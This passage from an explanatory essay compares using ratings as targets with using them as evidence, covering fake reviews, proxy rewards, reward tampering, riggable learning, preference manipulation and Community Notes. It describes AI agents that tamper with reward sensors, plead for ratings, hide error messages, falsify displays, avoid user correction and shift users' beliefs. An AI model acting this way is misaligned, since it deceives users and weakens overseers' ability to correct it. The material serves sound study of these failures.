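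A common safeguard is to penalise a chat model for moving far from its starting behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this may not help when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, because optimisation can still produce a model no better than the one it started from. In other cases, the paper proves, true value grows without limit despite the errors. A designer therefore needs to know how often very large errors occur, which is hard to learn from ordinary data because they are rare.

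### When a reward changes what a rating means

People also distort ratings deliberately when a high rating brings them a reward. In *Suspicious Perfection*, Nguyen (2026) models a platform on which half the sellers offer high quality. Each seller has an honest rating between 4.4 and 5.0, and a higher honest rating is better evidence of quality. Sellers can buy fake five-star reviews, which cost some sellers less than others. To display 5.0, a seller with an honest 4.9 needs one fake review for every honest one, and a seller with a 4.4 needs eleven. Buyers know all this and draw the right conclusions from what they see.

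The platform then adds a bonus for displaying 5.0, such as a better place in search results. In the table, a bonus of 1 is worth as much to a seller as changing buyers from certain that quality is low to certain that it is high.

| Bonus for displaying 5.0 | Chance of high quality at 4.9 | Chance of high quality at 5.0 | Sellers displaying 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 79% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 50% |
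| 16 | 81% | 53% | 93% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% | 99.998% |

With a bonus of 2, sellers rated 5.0 are worse on average than sellers rated 4.9. Nguyen assumes that among sellers with the same honest rating, good and bad ones are equally likely to cheat. So when some sellers cheat their way from 4.9 to 5.0, the mix of good and bad sellers left at 4.9 does not change. The sellers who arrive at 5.0 lower its average quality because they come from lower ratings. Fewer sellers also fake their way up to 4.9, since most of those willing to pay would rather fake a 5.0 and get the bonus.

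This reversal requires more than cheap fake reviews. Nguyen proves that a score can be a worse sign than the one just below it only if the higher score earns an extra reward. Without that reward, a cheating seller would have no reason to pay more for a higher score that buyers trusted no more than the lower one. Only sellers who had earned the higher score would then have it, so it would be the better sign.

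A platform that ranks sellers by their star ratings rewards them for high ratings. Using the rating as a target gives sellers a reason to fake it, which makes it a worse target.

Buyers who reason carefully can prefer the 4.9, but they can't recover the information that faking destroyed. With a bonus of 100, a 4.9 is still a good sign, but almost no seller displays one, and buyers choose hardly better than with no ratings. Sellers can also respond to buyers' inference by faking 4.9s. When Nguyen made buyers' trust more than twice as valuable to sellers, with the bonus at 2, more sellers faked a 4.9, and its advantage over 5.0 almost disappeared.

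Nguyen also considers a platform that divides a fixed amount of exposure according to the estimated quality behind each score instead of the score itself. A higher rating is then always evidence of higher quality, and the platform in effect uses the stars as evidence when it rewards sellers. It would have to estimate quality from something else, such as audits or complaints, because the sellers are faking the stars.

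Nguyen chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from a real platform. The model holds quality fixed, so it leaves out any bonus that leads sellers to improve their service. Buyers in the model see only the score, whereas real buyers can often see how many reviews it is based on.

*Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulates ratings of 50 items by users who are more likely to rate items that already have a high average. A single malicious reviewer gives the worst item the top rating and the best item the bottom one. When items had no earlier reviews, these two ratings noticeably increased the overall error and could lift the worst item many places in the ranking, but when each item already had five or ten honest reviews, the effect on overall error was close to negligible. Honest users rate without bias, but the false ratings change which items they look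 at.

Shrinkage limits the initial damage from such an attack. With thumbs-ups instead of stars and the Beta(7, 3) prior, one false approval gives an unrated item a displayed average of 100 per cent but an estimate of 73 per cent. One false disapproval gives a displayed average of zero but an estimate of 64 per cent. Fujisaki and Yang similarly recommend giving popularity less weight until an item has enough honest reviews. Their simulation covers only one attacker, who acts at the start, so it doesn't show how well this would work against a group or a later attack.

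### How much a fixed target must contain

A more detailed target might be more accurate, and so safer to maximise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much detail the target would need if a very capable agent were maximising it. In their model, a designer fixes a *proxy reward*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome and stands in for what she wants. The agent then learns how the world works and follows the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

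They compare the result with two baselines. One is a policy chosen without any information, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is a capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward and remakes the world to suit it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two. To reach the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

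*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*v*, *b*).

Here *I* is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about what the designer wants, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The threshold is *v*, and *b* is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *b*, and it grows as *b* approaches zero.

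The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If *v* is 0.5, *b* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures in practice, suggesting that identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones were unattainable. The theorem gives only the form of the bound, so the conclusion that a safe proxy is out of reach rests on this informal estimate.

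The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes form groups of equal value, but still assumes that knowing the value of one group reveals nothing about another. People's preferences surely have more pattern than that, so a system could learn more from the same number of ratings.

A system can infer its proxy from ratings and still have this problem. The proof begins with proxies that equal the posterior mean of the true reward, so it covers a system that infers preferences once, freezes the estimate and maximises it. Such a system does badly because it has too little information about the outcomes it can reach. Its estimates are right on average, so the optimiser's curse is not the cause.

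However, the agent in the model uses what it learns about the world only to make plans. If it also treated this knowledge as evidence of what the designer wants, and had a correct prior, it would do at least as well on average as the harmless policy, because it could always choose that policy. Marklund and colleagues mention continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy but leave open when it would work.

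There is also a proof that a very rough proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy, pursued with some degree of restraint, will beat a policy chosen without that information. This requires that some of the policies that look equally good without the information would turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the proxy or the degree of restraint.

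The table shows how these conditions affect the choice between taking scores at face value and treating them as evidence. The ranking can also change when the system influences its own ratings, when all of an item's support comes from one group, or when a count doesn't show how strongly people feel.

| Condition | Effect of treating scores as evidence |
|---|---|
| Same prior and equal normal noise; the system must pick one item | Same ranking, same choice |
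| The same, with a known alternative or a cost of acting | Same ranking, but the system may decide not to act |
| An error that raises every new item's score equally | Same ranking, but the system may decide not to act |
| Some items have many more ratings than others | The ranking can change |
| A few scores contain very large errors | The ranking changes among extreme scores |
| One score earns an extra reward | That score can rank below the one beneath it |
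| Some types of item get more approval than the satisfaction they bring | The ranking can change |

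## Whether inference removes a system's motive to influence its ratings

A rating is weaker evidence when the system has pushed people to give it. Suppose the film assistant is deciding whether to keep a film on the household's permanent list, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the household values the film. The household gives five stars with probability 0.8 if it values the film and 0.2 if it doesn't. The assistant can also plead for five stars just before the rating screen appears, which raises those probabilities to 0.95 and 0.85. Keeping the film is worth +1 if the household values it and −1 if it doesn't, and dropping it is worth 0.

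| | Without pleading | With pleading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of five stars | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that the household values the film, after five stars | 80% | 53% |
| The same chance, after fewer stars | 20% | 25% |
| Expected value of acting on the rating | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Pleading is a clear gain under target use because it makes five stars much more likely, but it is a loss under evidence use. Without pleading, the assistant keeps the film after five stars, for an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Five stars come half the time, so the rating is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With pleading, five stars come 90% of the time but leave the assistant almost as unsure as before. Keeping the film then has an expected gain of only about 0.056, so the rating is worth 0.9 × 0.056, or about 0.05.

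Changing the payoffs would not make pleading useful. Pleading has the same effect as collecting honest ratings and then randomly turning 82 per cent of the lower ones into five stars and 2 per cent of the five-star ones into something lower. The assistant could scramble honest ratings this way itself if that ever helped, so it can't gain by getting the household to do it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines when one signal is less informative than another using the same test, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell.

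An assistant that uses ratings as evidence does have a motive to make them more informative. If it asked for the rating the next morning and this moved the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the rating would be worth 0.40 instead of 0.30. An assistant that uses ratings as its target would be indifferent to the change, since it would still get five stars half the time.

### When a system misreads the ratings it has influenced

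The assistant avoids pleading only if it understands that pleading changes what five stars mean. Suppose it has learned from experience that pleading brings five stars 90 per cent of the time, but it still uses the original figures to interpret a five-star rating. It then expects pleading to gain 0.6 on 90 per cent of occasions, an average of 0.54, which is more than the 0.30 from an honest rating. So it pleads, but actually gains 0.05.

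The assistant's own beliefs contain a sign of the mistake before it acts. It now gives a 50 per cent chance that the household values the film, but it expects its estimate after the rating to average 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. No consistent Bayesian can expect this. Anyone who knew that the evidence would raise their estimate on average should have raised it already. The rule is called *conservation of expected evidence*:

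Σ *P*(*r* | *a*) × *P*(*u* | *r*, *a*) = *P*(*u*), summed over the possible ratings *r*,

for any action *a* that neither changes the preference *u* nor reveals anything about it. As Everitt and Hutter put it, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk in it, though seeing milk should.

Consistent beliefs are enough to stop the assistant from pleading, even if it doesn't know exactly how a plea affects people. If 90 per cent of films get five stars and the household values only half of all films, it can value at most 56 per cent of the five-star films, so pleading is worth at most 0.10. Pleading would look better than honest rating only if the assistant put that share above 67 per cent, which would contradict its own forecast.

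Everitt and Hutter built this check into a design called *value reinforcement learning*. The agent makes two forecasts of the reward *r* in each state *s*. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the chance that it will receive that reward, by whatever means. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the chance that the person's true utility function gives that reward, according to the agent's prior over utility functions, *C*(*u*). The agent may take only those actions for which the two forecasts agree in every state that could result. The value of an action then reduces to

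Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*), summed over states and utility functions,

in which the reward no longer appears. The constraint would forbid the film assistant's plea, because the assistant forecasts five stars 90 per cent of the time and its beliefs about the household imply 50 per cent. Nobody would have to list pleading as a kind of manipulation.

In one example, the learner is a chess program that assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to losing being worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the program loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report +1. It gives this plan the top score because it treats the report as proof that losing was good. With the constraint, losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the program ranks the neutral result higher.

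In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires a prior that matches the reward forecasts wherever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter derived their prior from two states in which they knew the sensor worked.

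The constraint compares only how often each reward occurs. Suppose a software update made the household's star ratings random, but five stars still came half the time. The two forecasts would agree, and an assistant that interpreted the stars as before would still expect 0.30 from them. It would have no motive to cause the fault or to avoid it.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that pursues a utility function it doesn't know and must learn from observation. According to Everitt and Hutter, whether such an agent manipulates its evidence depends on the rule the designer must supply for turning observations into beliefs about utility.

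Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out which rules are safe. The agent follows a plan π, which produces a history *h* of actions and observations. The learning rule then gives each reward function *R* a probability, *P*(*R* | *h*). The value of the plan is

*V*(π) = Σ *P*(*h* | π) × *P*(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*), summed over histories and reward functions.

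The plan affects the history, which in turn determines which reward function the agent ends up with. An agent can therefore raise *V* by steering itself towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning rule *riggable* if the agent's choice of plan can change the average reward function it expects to learn, and *unriggable* if it can't. A rule is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. In that case the history is just evidence about those facts, μ:

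*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) × *P*(μ | *h*), summed over the possible facts μ.

The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and medicine brings a reward of 1 if medicine is the goal. The same rule can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | What choosing a parent can change | Type of learning |
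|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The answer, if they disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | The career | Riggable |

In the last case the child asks the mother, because her answer leads to the larger reward. The child would ask her even with a 1-point penalty for doing so, since 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 that comes from asking the father. Yet with that penalty, asking her leaves the child a point worse off than asking the father, whether the child is judged as a would-be banker or a would-be doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable rule never makes this kind of sacrifice, while any riggable rule leads to one under some relabelling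 of the reward functions.

They also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither of them. Not asking left its goal as an even mixture of the two careers, so it could take the money and credit itself with 4.9 points. Judged by what the parents would have said, it scored −0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", another agent could have predicted her answer but still walked over to hear it, and lost 0.4 points by doing so.

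Even an unriggable rule can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so no check on averages will detect the switch. But the program will make it, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

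The film assistant's learning is uninfluenceable if it treats the household's taste as a fact settled before the rating and uses the same observation model to predict and interpret star ratings. It is riggable if it defines a good film as one that gets five stars.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning rule becomes uninfluenceable if the system pursues the feedback people would have given had it followed a fixed policy, as in the design described earlier. For example, an agent might be told to follow the instructions someone would have put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. It would then gain nothing by writing the instructions itself. Likewise, the film assistant could aim for the films that would have earned five stars without a plea.

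Uninfluenceable learning makes correction harder. A rule that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, according to Armstrong and colleagues. Designers therefore have to work out a great deal in advance, including the observation model, where sceptics of inference expect mistakes.

### The conditions in Claim 4

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result by drawing diagrams of what causes what. A system has a motive to change something only if the change can lead, through some chain of causes, to more of what the system pursues. If the film assistant pursues the household's satisfaction directly, a rating can affect that satisfaction only by changing what the assistant does next. So it has no use for a high rating as such. Their Claim 4 is that a system of this kind can have only one motive regarding people's feedback, which is to make it more informative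 about what they want. The claim rests on three assumptions:

1. Feedback affects the world only through the system's own actions.
2. Feedback carries no information about how the world will develop, beyond what it shows about people's preferences.
3. People's satisfaction does not depend on the feedback itself.

Ordinary ratings can violate all three conditions. Public stars influence what strangers watch, so an assistant that is confident that a film is good might plead for stars to help other people find it, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Low stars may also be a sign that a household is about to cancel its subscription, which gives the assistant a reason to influence ratings to learn about cancellations. Passengers who like a taxi driver may want her to have a five-star average, in which case the stars are part of what they value.

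When feedback is private and matters only as evidence, inference can give a system a reason to reveal its own failures. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she should not run it, because she would lose half a point on average. With a log, she can skip the experiment when the installation has failed, and she gains half a point on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas a system trained to earn her approval may do better by hiding the error messages.

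### Judging plans by the present rule

A system can also lose the motive to tamper without inferring anything, if it predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. Rewriting the function to award full marks gains it nothing, because the current function scores that plan too. Approval-directed agents get some of their protection in this way. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

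This stops pleading only if the rule scores the right thing. If the assistant's present rule is one point per star, pleading scores very well, because it changes the stars without changing the rule. If the rule scores what happened that evening, such as whether the household watched to the end, extra stars add nothing to the score. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems. In their example of input tampering, an agent is rewarded for the diamonds it sees, so it tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera.

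One remedy is to score the whole history of actions and observations, which Dewey called *observation-utility maximisation*. Such a rule could give the film assistant 0.6 for keeping a film after unprompted five stars and 0.06 for keeping it after five stars it had begged for, the same figures the Bayesian assistant calculates. Armstrong and colleagues point out that any learning rule is equivalent to one fixed reward function over histories, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. The sceptics are therefore right that inference only produces a new score to maximise, although the new score depends on how the assistant got its stars.

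Everitt and colleagues compare agent designs in a grid world where people want diamonds moved to a goal area. The agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects it, and stepping on certain tiles switches the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Design | What the best agent does | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers everything | Protection against tampering |
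| Uses its present rule and plans around later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Willingness to accept correction |
| Uses its present rule and ignores later changes to it | Passes the user and gathers diamonds | Planning for corrections that may come |
| Infers what the user wants | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds | Reliability when the observation model is wrong |
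| Predicts what the user would have said under a fixed, harmless policy | Gathers diamonds | Response to corrections that the user would not have made under that policy |

The third design is the strongest alternative to inference. An agent built this way has no motive to influence its reward function, even to get more information, and the design needs fewer assumptions than Claim 4. But the agent doesn't plan for corrections, so it may spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, another hour taking them out. An agent that infers preferences can anticipate a correction and avoid actions it might have to undo. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that an agent infers what people want but ignores the prospect of changes to its learning rule. It would then have no motive to stop people from replacing that rule.

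Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, made a practical version of the present-rule approach. When an agent has a surprising experience, their method predicts how the agent would behave after further training with and without that experience. It scores both predictions using the agent's present estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. If that estimate is always within ε of the truth, accepting an experience can reduce true performance by at most 2ε.

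In seven simulated tasks, ordinary training led agents to exploit faults in the reward, such as a button that gave 5 points for moving a box the wrong way. The new method performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, freezing the agent's early reward model did equally well in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection therefore came from starting with a good model. The method needs some early experience that contains no exploitation. In the box task, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough, but without them the method did no better than ordinary training. If the early model already rewards the wrong thing, the method may preserve the error.

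One task also shows the problem with inputs. The agent had to water tomatoes, but a bucket made every tomato look watered. The method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a model that tracked which tomatoes had actually been watered.

### Getting information by unwelcome means

Claim 4 allows a system to want more information, and there are bad ways to get it. In the pleading example, an honest rating is worth 0.30 to the assistant, and knowing for certain whether the household values the film would be worth 0.50. The assistant will question the household as hard as it must to be certain, as long as it counts the annoyance as less than the 0.20 difference. If the designer left annoyance out of the satisfaction scale, the assistant will always do this. Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a danger for this reason.

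Deception can also help an assistant learn what a person wants. Emmons and colleagues imagine a user choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which brand she likes. But the assistant will later have to choose the type of processor for her, and it can learn much more by altering the display so that one machine appears to have graphics processors, then watching which she picks. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, if the person simply picks what she likes best each time, the best assistant must falsify what she sees, even though it shares her goals completely. Most people would still object to being shown false options.

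This motive disappears if she and the assistant can talk freely, because she can tell it what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, since answering questions takes time, and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

A system may also hold back information because people make mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, a user must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. A short summary shows which is better, and a full manual also shows by how much. If she errs more often when less seems to be at stake, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the best assistant gives her only the summary. That seems harmless for a software setting, but the same reasoning would let a system decide how much people should know about more important choices.

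### Changing what people want

The results so far assume that people's preferences are fixed. Suppose the assistant could raise the chance that the household values the film from 50 to 90 per cent by showing it carefully chosen trailers for a few months. Keeping the film would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, far more than the 0.30 from an honest rating. The estimate of 90 per cent would be correct. This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because that rule concerns evidence about a fact, and the assistant has changed the fact itself. An assistant that aims to satisfy whatever the household ends up wanting has a motive to make those wants easier to satisfy, however well it infers them.

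Even the obvious fix, serving the preferences people have at the start, can leave a system with a motive to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but it would turn him into a believer, who would rate each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, while one that serves his initial preferences will leave him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system arrives, serving his initial preferences means keeping him one, and pulling him back if he starts to have doubts.

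Serving initial preferences can also change people in ways they come to hate. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one once he achieved it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows only plans that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference the person could come to have, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. We also can't tell manipulation from help by the payoffs alone, because the same payoffs could describe someone who dreads taking up running and later loves it.

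Newer work tries to handle changing preferences without ruling out all influence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies assistants whose users may want something different in each round, including cases where the change depends on earlier rounds. The assistant sees only what the user does. Each round's reward depends on what the user wants in that round, so the model covers learning to keep up with a user's changing preferences, but not whether those changes are good.

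*Constructive Alignment* argues that systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should set limits on the influence. Under its proposal, a system would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to several constraints. One limits the conflict that may build up between the person's short-term wants and deeper values. Another limits how much the person would object to the outcome when looking back. This second constraint uses the preferences the person has at the end, so a system that had converted Bob could satisfy it easily. The paper also proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and in a case like Bob's, protection would have to come mostly from these limits. It offers a mathematical sketch and leaves open how large a shift to allow.

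The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes laboratory studies that found measurable changes in people's beliefs after they talked to AI systems. It states that these systems are often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise, and that training on user feedback could make AI-written content more persuasive.

Users' ratings may not reveal that a system has influenced them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants scored good and harmful options before and after talking to an AI agent. They rated the agents about equally, even though some were built to manipulate them. A company would therefore need other evidence to detect this kind of influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence as any departure from how people's preferences would have developed if the system had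 done nothing. A company could estimate that departure by withholding the system from a random group of users and comparing how the two groups' preferences change. It would still have to decide whether the system's influence left people better off.

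## Whether inference withstands raters who try to game it

The teenager who gives every documentary a thumbs-down to get more comedies will succeed if the film assistant only counts votes. If the assistant has an observation model for each person in the household, the trick soon fails, because a thumbs-down that the teenager would give any documentary is not evidence about a particular one. But a teenager who understands this can approve a few documentaries first, so that the assistant treats the next thumbs-down as evidence.

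X, formerly Twitter, faces both tactics on a much larger scale. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees only the notes that do well. When the programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be favourable. A large political group could reach that figure without anyone else's support. In February 2022 X stopped counting votes this way and began to infer each note's helpfulness from the ratings. Meta, TikTok and Google have since started similar programmes.

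### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The method comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built it at Twitter. It scores the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how favourable ratings tend to be.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency.
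- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

An algorithm looks for the values of all these terms that best reproduce the ratings. It assigns similar viewpoints to people who have judged the same notes alike, without anyone telling X what their politics are. X publishes a note if its inferred helpfulness reaches about 0.40 and it passes some further checks.

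A simplified example shows how this differs from counting. Suppose raters on one side have a viewpoint of 1 and raters on the other have −1, and ignore the overall mean and leniency. Ninety raters on the first side approve of a note (a rating of 1), and ten on the second side reject it (a rating of 0). To match both groups, the note's helpfulness plus its viewpoint must equal 1, and its helpfulness minus its viewpoint must equal 0, so helpfulness and viewpoint are both 0.5. If both sides give another note an average of 0.7, its helpfulness is 0.7 and its viewpoint is 0.

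| Ratings from the first side | Ratings from the second side | Average of all ratings | Inferred helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 raters, all in favour | 10 raters, all against | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 990 raters, all in favour | 10 raters, all against | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Average of 0.7 | Average of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The average ranks the first note above the third, and inference reverses that order. Simple vote-stuffing fails here because, as the second row shows, another 900 supporters from the same side raise the average but do not change the inferred helpfulness.

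These figures are not on the same scale as X's threshold of 0.40. The real model first removes the overall mean and leniency, and it uses *regularisation*, a penalty on large values that limits how much a few ratings can move the estimates. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that such a penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. Community Notes therefore uses ratings as evidence in the sense defined earlier, with the formula as its observation model and the penalties as its prior.

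Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on helpfulness five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. If the ninety supporters were the only raters, any helpfulness and viewpoint values that added up to 1 would fit their ratings. With the unequal penalties, the model assigns about five-sixths of the support to viewpoint and one-sixth to helpfulness, so the note scores only about 0.17. The model treats one-sided support as mostly partisan until someone from the other side agrees.

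Few notes pass this test. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025 contributors had cast 126.9 million ratings, 59.7 per cent of them "helpful", but only 7.9 per cent of the 1.85 million notes had helpful status. Another 4.0 per cent had been marked not helpful, and the remaining 88.1 per cent needed more ratings. The programme has kept growing. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) used June 2026 data containing 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people, after excluding notes and raters with very few ratings.

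The notes that inference selects seem to be better than those selected by the old 84 per cent rule. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. Notes chosen by inference made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans in particular found the notes chosen by inference more helpful, by about 10 percentage points. A later survey put the effect of these notes at 26 per cent, so their advantage may be smaller than it first appeared.

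Outside evidence is weaker. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch. In a sample of 160 notes, ten independent evaluators scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new method also gave a verdict on a smaller share of notes.

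### How one side can block a note

In the simplified model, inferred helpfulness is always halfway between the two sides' averages, so the size of each side makes no difference. If one side's average for the note that both had rated at 0.7 falls to 0, the note's inferred helpfulness drops to 0.35, however many people on the other side approve of it.

People organise campaigns to sway ratings. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, which asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as not helpful. The note had earned helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status about a day after the appeal. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since other people's later ratings can also change a note's status. Reporters found at least twenty more appeals by this channel and one other.

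A side can also block a note without organising. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update. He had gained 21,870, but a news feed had loaded the other candidates' votes a minute before his. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* counts 51 notes that corrected the claim, none of which X showed to the public. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked. Some raters may have been protecting a useful rumour and others may have believed it. The model cannot distinguish the two groups, because both would give the same ratings.

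The problem extends beyond one election. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reported that the watchdog NewsGuard found notes on only 13, or 6.9 per cent, of the posts it identified as spreading false claims about the midterms.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the published algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. When honest raters' ratings were about as sparse as those on X, it withheld more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes in every condition.

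They then added raters who deliberately marked down any note good enough to publish. These raters did not coordinate, yet once they made up about 12 per cent of the total and did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. In other simulations, a minority of 5 to 20 per cent could keep notes it targeted from appearing.

X has a filter that is supposed to prevent this by removing raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. It worked well while bad raters were fairly rare. But once they made up more than about 12 per cent of raters, they could change the verdicts to match their own ratings, so the filter stopped removing them.

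### Learning which raters to trust

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method for judging raters when nobody knows the right answers. It estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together. For each rater, it estimates the probability of each response given each true answer. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's errors against it. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

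The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose a note is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful before anyone rates it. One rater, who is right 90 per cent of the time, calls it helpful, and five raters, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, call it unhelpful. If their errors are independent, the odds that the note is helpful are 9 to 1.5⁵, or about 9 to 7.6, which is a 54 per cent chance.

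It may seem odd that anyone could learn these accuracies without an answer key, but the raters' agreement with one another reveals them. Suppose raters A and B agree on 74 per cent of notes, A and C on 58 per cent, and B and C on 56 per cent. If their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate on good and bad notes, then for any two raters

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1),

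where *p* and *q* are their accuracies. Solving the three equations gives 90 per cent for A, 80 for B and 60 for C.

Accuracies of 10, 20 and 40 per cent fit equally well. This is a small version of the mirror image that Armstrong and Mindermann found in people's behaviour, and researchers usually exclude it by assuming that most raters do better than chance. It is just as important to assume that raters are independent, because those who copy one another or follow the same instructions agree more often than their accuracy would explain, and so look more reliable than they are.

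Dawid and Skene's method takes the ratings as given. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, considers raters' incentives. Suppose 90 per cent of notes are good and a careful rater judges a note correctly 80 per cent of the time. A rater who finds a flaw should lower her probability that the note is good to 69 per cent, but she should still expect a 62 per cent chance that another careful rater will approve it. If the platform rewards her for agreeing with the other rater, she does best to hide the flaw and approve the note.

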